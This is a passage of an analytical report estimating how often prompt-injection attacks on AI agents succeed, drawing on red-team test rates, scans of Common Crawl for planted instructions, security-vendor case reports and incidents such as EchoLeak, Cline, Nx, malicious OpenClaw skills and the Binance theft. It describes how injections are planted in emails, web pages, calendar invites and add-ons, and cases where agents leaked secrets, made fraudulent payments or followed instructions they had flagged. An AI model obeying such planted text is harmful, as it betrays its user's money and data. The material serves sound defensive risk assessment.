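The 95% in the table is right only if every situation is equally risky, and the average can't show whether that is true. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenarios and the model resists 97.1% of single tries. That score could come from a model that fails 2.9% of the time in every scenario, in which case 100 tries in each would break about 95% of them. It could also come from a model that always fails in 29 scenarios and never in the other 971, in which case 100 tries would still break only 2.9%.

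In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by SuperAlign, repeated attacks succeeded far less often than the simple formula predicts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded in 17.8% of cases on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, they would have reached 78.6% after eight attempts and near-certainty long before 200. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, which is good for the defender, but 78.6% is still a high success rate.

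If attackers don't improve with practice, the worst case for a given score is roughly when attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If they learn from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the risk can be higher than the formula predicts. In an adaptive test, the attacker usually sees everything the agent did, while a stranger who emails Ines sees nothing unless the attack works. But the stranger can practise on their own account and send her only the version that worked.

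An attack that works on one person's agent can also work on another's, even when the agents run on different models. According to Zou's summary, 15% to 50% of attacks carry over from one model to another.

### From the test to the inbox

Several features of tests exaggerate the danger to an ordinary user. A criminal would have to guess the set-up, but the tester already knows it and often runs the model without the product's other safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, switching safeguards on cut the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Researchers also prefer difficult cases, such as the 40 tasks that He and colleagues chose because they were vulnerable, since they learn little from a test that every model passes.

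Other features make tests understate the danger. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks miss the new ones attackers invent, as Nassi's results show. Many tests are also short. Gray Swan's sessions for the Beam report set goals that an agent could accomplish in a single turn, whereas a Dot may work for days and carry notes from one task to the next. *INFUSE* reports a link between task length and attack results, but calls for controlled experiments before anyone treats length as a cause.

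An agent's set-up can affect its security more than the choice of model. According to SuperAlign, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted programming environment, even over 200 attempts, but attacks succeeded in most cases when the same model operated a computer through the screen. Opus 4.6 also ran Irarrázaval's OpenClaw agent, which did not reveal its secret in 6,000 emailed attempts. Someone who knew only the programming result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model use a screen. Test scores are therefore most informative about products that resemble the test, and few tests so far resemble a personal agent with mail, a browser, payments and a long memory.

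Tests are more dependable for comparing two versions of one product under the same attack than for predicting how often attacks will succeed in use. The drop from 3.77% to 0.21% is good evidence that OpenAI's newer model is harder to hijack, even if neither figure applies to Ines's inbox. The high rates from adaptive tests probably overstate how often a crude bulk email would work against Muse or Dots. A patient attacker who targets one person could probably succeed more often than the low rates from fixed tests suggest.

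Checking such forecasts would require comparing how often a product resists attacks in tests with how often it resists attacks that reach real users, and no maker seems to have published both. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* describes a small test of finished products that comes a little closer to daily use than most. The testers gave twelve consumer assistants a link to a page with a hidden instruction and checked the server's logs to see what they did. One obeyed and three warned the user. A single instruction and twelve products are too few to estimate a rate, and the testers wrote the instruction themselves. Another trial tested 13 models against injections that people had planted on real web pages, which are the kind of attacks agents are likely to meet.

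## How often do attackers plant instructions on the web?

The trial with 13 models was part of a larger study of how often people plant such instructions. This frequency affects the second factor in the loss formula, the chance that an agent encounters an attack, which no laboratory test can measure. The best evidence so far comes from two searches of an archive of the public web. Security companies have added examples of what attackers try, drawn from their own monitoring, but these don't show how common such attempts are.

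### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a new snapshot of the public web every month. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

Running a language model over that many pages would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers searched for phrases instead. They collected phrases typical of injections from earlier papers and reports and added variants, for a total of 3,963. These matched 27,860 passages. Many were harmless, because articles about prompt injection tend to quote examples. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups of similar ones, and kept the passages that worked as instructions to an AI system.

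The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, so more than half of the original matches were false alarms. They then ran similar searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, which can find servers that no web page links to. This brought the count to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases help describe what people plant but can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers retrieved only matching pages and have no total to divide by.

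Injections cluster on a few sites. Affected hosts in Common Crawl average 34 affected pages each, and site operators themselves planted 80.6% of the injections. People who post job adverts, product listings and similar material on someone else's platform planted another 17.6%. Visitors who left comments planted only 1.8%, or 220 injections. Those 220 probably matter disproportionately to personal agents, because a comment lets a stranger put text on a website the user trusts.

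People also seem to copy one another's injections. The 15,387 injections follow 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the total. Khodayari and colleagues stress that this reuse does not prove coordination.

### What the instructions are for

Most of the injections have little to do with robbing the owners of personal agents.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
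| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The counts cover all three sources, and they add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several aims.

Planted instructions usually target software that collects web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but many of the people behind it are probably website owners who want to spoil their pages for data collectors. If Ines's agent opens such a page, the worst likely result is a useless summary. In a smaller and more dangerous group of 157 cases, the instruction was a command that could delete files or a database if an agent with the right permissions ran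 it.

Fewer than one injection in 1,000 was an attempt to steal data. Of these 13 attempts, nine targeted the AI system's own standing instructions and four targeted secrets such as access keys. At least one also included a request for a comic poem, which suggests that not all of the attempts were serious.

Promotion is a more realistic problem for people who shop through an agent. Of the injections in this group, 1,040 promote content or a product and 502 demand a positive review, and some do both. An agent looking for a wedding caterer for Ines might recommend one because of an instruction on the caterer's website. The agent would have been compromised, but Ines might never notice and might be happy with the caterer.

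### How long they stay up

To see how old the injections were, the researchers looked for earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from the relevant time, 93.1% already had an injection three months before the October 2025 snapshot, 77.3% six months before, and 65.8% a year before. Most of these injections are therefore older than OpenClaw and can't have been written with it in mind.

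This method is more likely to catch injections that last. A monthly snapshot will usually miss an instruction that someone puts up for a week and then removes, so the figures don't show how long a newly planted instruction survives. A later check gives some idea. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions embedded in page content (34%) were gone, some because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. An instruction can also seem to be missing if a site shows automated browsers a different version of the page, so the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

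### What 13 models did with them

To test whether the planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different injections from their collection, each with the page it came from. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, from plain text to the server's complete response, and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read each output to see whether the model had followed the injection.

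| Models | Runs | Obeyed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Five medium-sized | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Three large | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Two closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

The closed models, whose makers don't publish them for download, were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The 0.6% rate comes from these two models and five successful injections, so it is only a rough guide to other closed models.

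The page format mattered more than the size of the model. In plain text, models obeyed 3.9% of injections overall, and the small models obeyed 8%. In the other formats, the overall rate was 1.1% or lower. The researchers attribute this to plain text removing clues about which parts of a page are meant for human readers, which makes an injection look like ordinary content. But errors also explain some of the low rates, because a model that produces no summary can't obey an injection. In the two longest formats, 20.3% and 25.8% of runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model.

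In six runs, the model identified the malicious injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These results suggest that a capable model will ignore nearly all of the crude instructions now on the web. They don't conflict with the much higher success rates in Nassi's tests, because those attacks were built to work on the products under test, while people who plant pranks on blogs usually haven't tested them. The trial also involved only summaries, so a model that obeyed an injection produced a strange summary. It is unknown whether an agent with tools would have sent a file or made a payment.

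### Google's scan

In a study published the same month, Google searched several snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It also began by looking for typical phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify suspicious passages as belonging to the page or out of place, and people reviewed the results.

Google also found website authors who used injections to help their readers, for instance by asking AI systems to add relevant context to a summary. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than the other injections it found. Several websites tried to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these simple instructions were unlikely to work.

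Google's reported 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 is a reason to repeat the scan, but it is too little to support a forecast. If injections kept rising by 32% every three months, they would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3), but Google doesn't say how many there were. A 32% rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, while one from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to explain that way unless a few big sites accounted for it. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the snapshots.

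The two studies broadly agree that serious attacks were rare on the public web. Their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the studies were independent, because both teams searched the same archive for similar phrases and would probably miss the same attacks.

### What security companies have found

Security companies publish more alarming reports, but each sells protection against the threat it describes. This gives them a reason to choose striking examples, though the examples may still be true.

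Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering, a secure browser and security software for AI systems. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, concludes that attackers are using indirect injection and describes 12 cases in detail. Four of these try to make an agent spend money by buying a subscription, making a donation, buying a pair of running shoes or transferring $5,000. Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 injections meant to get it past an AI system that reviews adverts. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real review system.

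In Unit 42's monitoring data, 28.6% of the attackers' aims were to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content checks. Khodayari and colleagues classed 1% of injections as harmful commands, far below Unit 42's share for destroying data. The difference may come from how each team defined its categories, or from a security company's data containing more malicious sites than a general archive does. Unit 42 publishes no totals, so 14.2% could mean a handful of pages or thousands.

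Forcepoint, which sells data and web security, published ten verified cases on 22 April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes two attempts to obtain money, a third to steal a secret key, and a fourth to delete what appear to be backups. Sewani calls all ten cases attacks, but some of the others look more like the work of website owners protecting or advertising their own pages. One is meant to stop AI systems from answering questions about copyrighted material, and another to make them credit the site's author and suggest hiring him.

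Both companies list the website with the $5,000 request, so adding up their reports would count it twice. Sewani thinks similar wording on several websites points to organised tools, but copying would explain it just as well. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Two cases from Zscaler, which sells cloud security to companies, look more like professional crime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page for programmers, where attackers told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and guided them through a cryptocurrency payment. On the other website, attackers impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make agents treat the site as the real one.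 In both cases the attackers had manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find their pages.

Zscaler built its own agent and tested it on these websites with 26 models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the real website. Four out of 26 is a share of models, not attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.6% for closed models in the summary trial. Still, it is what one would expect if injections work better when they fit the agent's task. A programmer's agent may well need a licence, but it has no reason to fill a summary with nonsense.

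The small price may also be deliberate. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that payments of $1 to $5 could be low enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the page requested.

### Tools for sale

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents. The article draws on research that Proofpoint, which sells email security, published in July, so the two reports are a single piece of evidence.

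Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that produces emails, PDF files, calendar invitations or web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Sellers also plan to put injections into online advertisements, which would let them reach agents through websites they don't control. The calendar tool is particularly relevant to personal agents because some calendars add invitations automatically, so an agent could read one before the user has opened it.

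Proofpoint reports advertisements for the tools but no sales. Its researchers doubted that agents would process one of the PDF samples as the seller intended. They had also not yet seen email injections used regularly or on a large scale, and suspected that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. The tools could make switching more attractive by sparing buyers the work of developing an attack.

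### Eight pages in a million

Only the Common Crawl part of the study by Khodayari and colleagues gives both a number of affected pages and a total to divide it by:

9,676 affected pages ÷ 1.2 billion pages ≈ 8 pages per million

That is about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every 3.4 years.

Across a large group of users, the same rate applies to many more pages. Meta's figures imply about 2.5 million daily users of Muse. If each user's agent read 100 random pages a day (an invented number), the agents would read 250 million pages a day in total.

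| Aim of the injection | Affected pages | One agent meets one every | 2.5 million agents meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9,676 | 3.4 years | 2,000 a day |
| Promotion | up to 1,257 | 26 years or more | up to 260 a day |
| Harmful commands | up to 141 | 230 years or more | up to 29 a day |
| Data theft | up to 10 | 3,300 years or more | up to 2 a day |

The last three rows are limits because the published counts for each aim include pages from Censys and Shodan. If the agents followed 0.6% of the injections they encountered, as the closed models did, there would be about 12 compromises a day among 2.5 million users, nearly all of them harmless.

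The choice of what to count as an attack changes the result about a thousandfold, from 2,000 encounters a day to two. People can therefore support opposite conclusions about how safe agents are by citing either the first row or the last. The lower rows are more relevant for estimating losses, because the upper rows include instructions that don't harm the reader, such as a site owner's request that AI companies not copy a biography.

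The rate is also less precise than it looks. One template accounts for 1,463 pages, about an eighth of all affected pages in the combined collection, but those pages are on only two hosts. If a few large websites added or removed such a template, the number of affected pages per million could change noticeably even if attackers' behavior didn't.

### Agents don't read at random

An agent may encounter injections more or less often than the average suggests, depending on which sites its user sends it to. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular websites and the highest concentration among those ranked between 100,000 and one million. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates, so an agent that mostly checks a bank balance and books flights through well-known companies should encounter fewer injections than the calculation implies. Shopping and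 job-listing sites had elevated rates even among some of the more popular ones, so people who use Muse mainly to shop have less reason to expect a low rate.

Many injections would also never reach an agent that reads only the text of a page. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 in Common Crawl were outside the page itself, in technical information that accompanies it.

Attackers don't place their pages at random either. Suppose an attacker gets one malicious page into the top results for a common search, and 10,000 agents open it in a day, five times the 2,000 daily encounters in the table. Adding one page to 1.2 billion would barely change the rate, so counting every page equally would miss this kind of change, however many pages were counted. Zscaler's cases show that criminals have already tried to attract agents through search results.

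### What the scans can't see

Ines's agent would have encountered its injection in an email, and web archives don't include private inboxes. The public evidence on email consists of examples. In October 2026 Barracuda, an email security company, analysed a phishing campaign aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the injected text could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that a person who had overlooked the message would open it. Barracuda also described an invoice email meant to make an assistant add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details.

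In both cases, the attacker only needs the agent to pass on a false message, and the user then takes the harmful action. Requiring approval for payments might not help, because the user would believe the payment was genuine. Barracuda's report shows that these emails exist, three months after Proofpoint had yet to see them regularly. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so its report doesn't show whether such emails have become common.

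Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. Agents with access to a user's accounts read both, and strangers can write much of the text there. Google has seen injections on social media and promised a separate study of them. Shared documents and private messages are even harder for outsiders to search.

Even on public pages, a phrase search finds only injections that contain a phrase on its list. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections in their collection openly try to replace the AI system's task, but this is partly because many of their search phrases express that aim. An attacker could avoid every phrase on the list by writing like an ordinary colleague or a software manual, and OpenAI says the most effective attacks now resemble this kind of persuasion. Because the method is better at finding pranks than careful criminal attacks, the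 low sophistication that both teams observed is weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. The search also missed instructions inside images and could miss those in languages other than English.

A website can also recognise an AI agent and show malicious instructions only to it. Common Crawl's software and a researcher checking the address in an ordinary browser would both get a harmless version of the page. Khodayari and colleagues list this among the limits of their study and describe their count as a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections, and the true number is unknown.

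The data are also old for this subject. Common Crawl took the October 2025 snapshot before OpenClaw's release, when few people had an agent that could read their mail and spend their money. Google's latest snapshot, from February 2026, came a few weeks after OpenClaw became popular and about seven months before Meta and OpenAI launched Muse and Dots.

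## Which attacks have succeeded outside tests?

Searches of the web count only attempted attacks. The evidence that attacks have hijacked real agents comes from incidents that a victim, vendor or researcher chose to make public. Nobody publishes a total to go with them, so they can't be used to estimate how common hijackings are, but they do show what attackers have achieved and how.

The table sorts the best-documented cases by the furthest stage that public accounts support.

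| Stage | Date | Product | What is known to have happened | Real victim? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An email could make the assistant leak company data; Microsoft fixed the flaw | None known | Yes |
| Demonstration | January 2026 | OpenClaw | A researcher's own agent emailed out a file of access keys | No | Yes |
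| Demonstration | May 2026 | Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building agents | Injected text could lead to code running on the host computer; Microsoft fixed the flaws | None known | Yes |
| Demonstration | July 2026 | Claude for Chrome | Another browser extension could make it read the user's mail | None known | No |
| Demonstration | September to November 2026 | Muse and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Researchers got past several protections | None known | In some cases |
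| Attempt | July 2025 | Amazon Q, a programming assistant | A tampered version carried an instruction to delete files; it failed to run | No damage reported | Planted inside the product |
| Attempt, probably compromise | February 2026 | Add-ons for OpenClaw | Researchers found 341 malicious add-ons in the public catalogue | Probably, number unknown | Mostly no |
| Compromise | February 2026 | Cline, a programming agent | A tampered version installed OpenClaw on users' computers | Yes, no serious harm reported | Probably, at the first step |
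| Loss | August 2025 | Nx, a programmers' tool | Malware stole credentials, partly by using victims' AI tools | Yes, 2,180 accounts | No |
| Loss | By June 2026 | Meta's support chatbot | Hackers took over well-known people's Instagram accounts | Yes | Hardly |
| Loss | October 2026 | Binance's internal AI tools | Thieves stole about $6.34 billion | Yes, a company | None reported |

Some rows fit the definitions only loosely. The Meta and Binance losses came through the companies' own AI systems. Only the Nx attackers used agents that the victims had set up themselves, and those agents were programming tools.

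### Flaws that researchers found first

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is probably the best-known prompt injection flaw in a finished product. Copilot answers questions using a company's mail, chats and documents, which makes it fairly similar to a personal agent. In June 2025 the company Aim Security announced that a stranger could send an employee one email and later receive internal information through Copilot. The employee only had to keep using Copilot as usual and did not need to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

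EchoLeak was a demonstration, though press articles often list it among attacks. It showed that a large company's assistant could leak data with its defences switched on and without any mistake by the user. Microsoft's statement about its customers is harder to assess, because Microsoft holds the logs and outsiders can't check how thoroughly it looked.

Semantic Kernel is a Microsoft toolkit that developers use to build agents. The flaws made public in May 2026 were in the code between the model and its tools. With these flaws, an injected instruction that would normally have produced a bad answer could instead run a program on the computer hosting the agent. A flaw in a toolkit is hard to count because it may affect every product built on the toolkit until each developer installs the repaired version, or none if no product uses the faulty part.

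Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covers four sets of findings that appeared within about ten days in July 2026, on targets ranging from a browser assistant to an agent's memory. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, because the assistant accepted the other extension's request as the user's own. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default, and critical for people who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently.

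Manifold found an ordinary programming mistake, a missing check on who had made a request, although the article presents all four findings as one shared flaw. A model that never obeyed an injected instruction would have been just as exposed. The attacker also had to get the victim to install a malicious extension, which is much harder than sending an email.

An early demonstration on OpenClaw is closer to the stranger's email to Ines. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* (2026) describes how Luca Beurer-Kellner, a research engineer there, emailed his own agent from a different address, pretending to be himself. He asked for the contents of a settings file that often holds keys to other services, along with a token for controlling the agent. The agent asked him whether to reply, and when he agreed, it sent the file.

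Beurer-Kellner was both the attacker and the person approving the request, so the trial doesn't show whether an unsuspecting owner would have refused. Snyk says he had tuned the agent to be unusually eager. But Snyk had also seen many people on X describe agents they had set up to read and answer mail without approval.

Snyk, which sells security tools for AI systems, gives no count of victims but relays two kinds of evidence from real use. Several people had published scans that found OpenClaw installations apparently reachable from the open internet, where anyone might be able to take control of one that lacked a password. OpenClaw's own documentation also describes early users who accidentally revealed lists of their files to a group chat, and people who tried to persuade the agent to explore its owner's disk. Only this last case is an attempted attack, because the scans found only possible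 openings for one and the file lists were revealed by accident.

### Tampered coding tools

The victims in most of the confirmed cases are programmers, who were the first large group to give agents broad permissions. Programmers also hold credentials for other people's systems, so their computers are more valuable to attackers than most people's.

In July 2025 an intruder added an instruction to Amazon Q, Amazon's programming assistant, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon published the tampered version as an official update to an extension with more than 900,000 installations. The intruder had gained access through a credential in Amazon's development system that had more permissions than it needed. According to Amazon, an error in the added code kept it from running, and no customer lost anything. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to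 embarrass Amazon over its security.

This instruction arrived as part of the product, so it was not untrusted content in the usual sense. Even a user who never let the assistant open a web page or a stranger's file would have received it. The case is better evidence about how software companies protect their updates than about how models treat text they read.

A month later, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for assembling large programs. The malware searched victims' computers for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for AI programming agents, such as Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and prompted any it found to help with the search. The security company Wiz counted 2,180 affected GitHub accounts and 7,200 affected code repositories.

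The attack fully compromised the agents that took part, since they did what the attacker wanted and their users lost data. But the malware was already running on the computer and could give the agent orders directly. It also collected many credentials with ordinary code, so some victims would have lost just as much without an agent. Wiz's totals cover the whole attack and don't show how much the AI tools added.

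Cline is the strongest case in which injected text probably led to real compromises. Its makers used an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public, and the agent had access to a system that could expose the credentials for publishing new versions. The security researcher Adnan Khan warned them, then published his findings in February 2026. Khan says somebody else found his test and used it on Cline. An unauthorised version went out on 17 February, stayed available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads.

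That number counts downloads, and automated systems will have made some of them, so fewer people were probably affected. Nobody has reported a theft. Even so, one injected instruction to one company's agent reached thousands of computers whose owners had only updated a tool. A risk estimate that counts hijacked agents would record this as one case.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills it found in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue of add-ons, and classified 341 (about 12%) as malicious. It traced 335 of those to one campaign, which tried to install a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs.

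The 12% is a share of the catalogue and is only weak evidence of how often people installed a malicious skill, since a handful of popular skills may account for most installations while hundreds of malicious ones are never installed. The expert who published a harmless fake skill reached thousands of people, so a malicious skill could have done the same. Koi didn't publish a count of victims, so the campaign is documented only as an attempt, though it very likely succeeded against some people.

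Most of these skills persuaded the owner to install something by presenting it as a requirement. This old trick would work with an add-on for any program. The consequences are worse with OpenClaw because a skill can give instructions to the agent as well as put software on the computer, and the agent may have access to the owner's files and accounts. Snyk notes that the project advises users in its documentation to treat skills as trusted code, advice that may mean little to owners without a technical background.

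### The Binance theft

The most expensive incident in the table began in June 2026, when an engineer at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was searching online for an AI coding product. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the engineer downloaded an altered installer for Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

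In September they messaged a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that they posed as a project director at a company that did not exist. After interviews that included a video call with a fake chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test to a work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, adds that the fraudsters had won the engineer's trust by sharing a social media account full of personal photos and videos. Landymore speculates that they may have made these with AI.

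On 20 October, working from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach the computers of two more engineers, who worked on the exchange's wallets. On one of those computers they found a stored credential that let them deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems.

Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. Within four minutes on the evening of 29 October, 233.46 million XRP left five wallets. About 18,270 bitcoin and large amounts of other currencies followed. The transfers bypassed Binance's usual withdrawal process. Binance's preliminary estimate of the total was $6.34 billion, according to EconoTimes.

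By 3 November, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion of this (about 45%) had been frozen or intercepted, which would leave roughly $3.5 billion out of reach. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (2026) reports that the exchange had replaced all the affected assets from its own funds by 13 November. Binance says none of its users lost money.

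The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). American authorities had already linked the group to large thefts meant to raise money for the North Korean government (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denies responsibility.

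Binance's public account describes attackers who abused access they had inherited from a compromised computer, and it does not mention prompt injection. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages does not stop an attacker who controls an employee's computer and can give orders as that employee. Limiting what the tool could reach, or checking again who was using it, might have helped. The tools were a company's internal systems, so the theft is not an example of a hijacked personal agent, though it may suggest what an attacker could gain by taking one over.

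Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, interprets the hack similarly in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the new element is that the victim had AI, and that this is the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. He attributes the rest to familiar methods: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he told the paper. Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but his list fits the steps Binance has described.

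Landymore's headline instead blames employees who were "vibe coding" (having an AI system write software from a description). That only loosely fits the June download. The engineer wanted an AI tool, but a fake installer for an ordinary tool did the damage, and a search for another popular program could have ended the same way.

It is still unclear how much the AI tools contributed. The attackers already controlled a computer inside the company and knew whom to look for, so they might have reached the wallet engineers another way, perhaps more slowly or with a greater chance of discovery. Segal recommends a precaution that has little to do with AI, which is to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine. This would have contained the coding test even if nobody noticed anything wrong.

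Binance's account may also change. Its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, pointed to one engineer's laptop. Four days later, the exchange described an operation of nearly five months that involved several computers and its own AI tools. Binance has since hired three security companies, Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, for an independent review, but had not disclosed any results by 26 November. Tuoi Tre News describes the review as an assessment of Binance's procedures and infrastructure, so it may not establish what the AI tools did. Verichains' chairman, Nguyen Le Thanh, has said that AI lets hackers move between systems in hours or minutes instead of weeks, but he was speaking about hackers in general, not reporting a finding.

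### Injected text, permissions and ordinary intrusion

Most of these incidents have more than one cause. A rough way to separate the causes is to ask, for each one, whether the harm would still have happened without it.

EchoLeak could not have existed without injected text, and the Cline attacker would have needed another way to get the publishing credentials. No other attack in the table that reached real victims clearly depended on injected text. The Instagram takeovers are a borderline case, closer to direct prompt injection if they count as injection at all.

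Tighter permissions would have prevented more of these attacks. A support chatbot without the power to hand over accounts could not have given them to the hackers, even if it agreed to. Amazon's intruder and Binance's thieves both relied on credentials with too wide a scope. In Cline's case, the same agent read strangers' text and could affect how the company published software, a combination that Willison and Meta, in its Rule of Two, both warn against. Separating those two jobs would have stopped the attack even if the model had followed the attacker's instructions.

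The Nx and Binance losses, the two largest incidents by number of victims and by money, would not have happened without ordinary intrusion (malware, stolen credentials and deceived employees). In both, the attackers used AI tools as they would any other useful program on a machine they had already taken over.

People who consider the practical risk low can fairly cite this pattern, which fits the argument that criminals prefer methods they know. The thieves with the most to gain spent months on a fake recruiter and a malicious download, and nothing in Binance's account suggests that they tried to plant instructions in something an agent would read. But one group's choice of method against an exchange is weak evidence about how criminals would attack owners of personal agents. Those criminals might send a million emails, and each theft would be too small to justify the cost of a fake recruiter.

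The incidents also support the third step of the case that the problem is unsolved, which concerns permissions. In many cases, a single failure became serious because of what a tool or credential was allowed to do. This step explains more of the harms so far than the first two, on how models confuse instructions with data, which explain few of them. It applies whether the attacker got in by persuading a model or by stealing a password, so limiting permissions would be worthwhile even if prompt injection were solved.

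The Binance attack is a discouraging example for those who rely on layered defences. The exchange caught the first infection and reacted sensibly, but the attackers used what they had learned to get around the next barrier, and the later ones failed one after another. Customers were protected because Binance could freeze some of the stolen funds with the help of others and pay for the rest, but there is no equivalent remedy for someone whose agent gives away a private document.

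### Losses to individuals

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hijacking an individual's personal agent and causing that person to lose money, data or access. This applies to OpenClaw, Muse and Dots, whether the attack used software flaws or malicious instructions.

Several cases come close to a successful attack outside tests. People who installed malicious OpenClaw skills are the most likely victims, but the published figures are for the skills, not for thefts. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, reported that malware had copied a real user's OpenClaw settings, including access tokens. The malware took the files directly from the disk and did not manipulate the agent. The journalist whose OpenClaw assistant sent out bank details had staged the attack himself. No known payment matches the $3 price of the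 fake software licence.

How reassuring this is depends on how many losses would become public. If every loss among the ten million people who have set up Muse became public, finding none would put the upper limit at about three losses in total, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to tests. If only one loss in 1,000 became public (an invented figure), the limit would be about 3,000.

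## What data would show how common attacks are?

The most useful missing figure is the number of compromises per million agent sessions, split by type of agent and by permission. A single average would mix agents that can spend money with agents that only read a calendar, so it could be low even if the agents that can do the most harm were compromised often.

Anyone who wants to publish this figure must first decide what to count. Ines's morning summary is clearly one session, but a Dot may work for days, so OpenAI might count each day as a session. If a false note in an agent's memory distorts ten later sessions, that could be one compromise or ten. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on whether repeats of a failure count once or many times, or on how to count harm spread over many people. Publishing both the number of attacks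 and the number of affected users would avoid much of this problem. In the Cline case, those numbers would have been one hijacked agent and up to 4,000 downloads.

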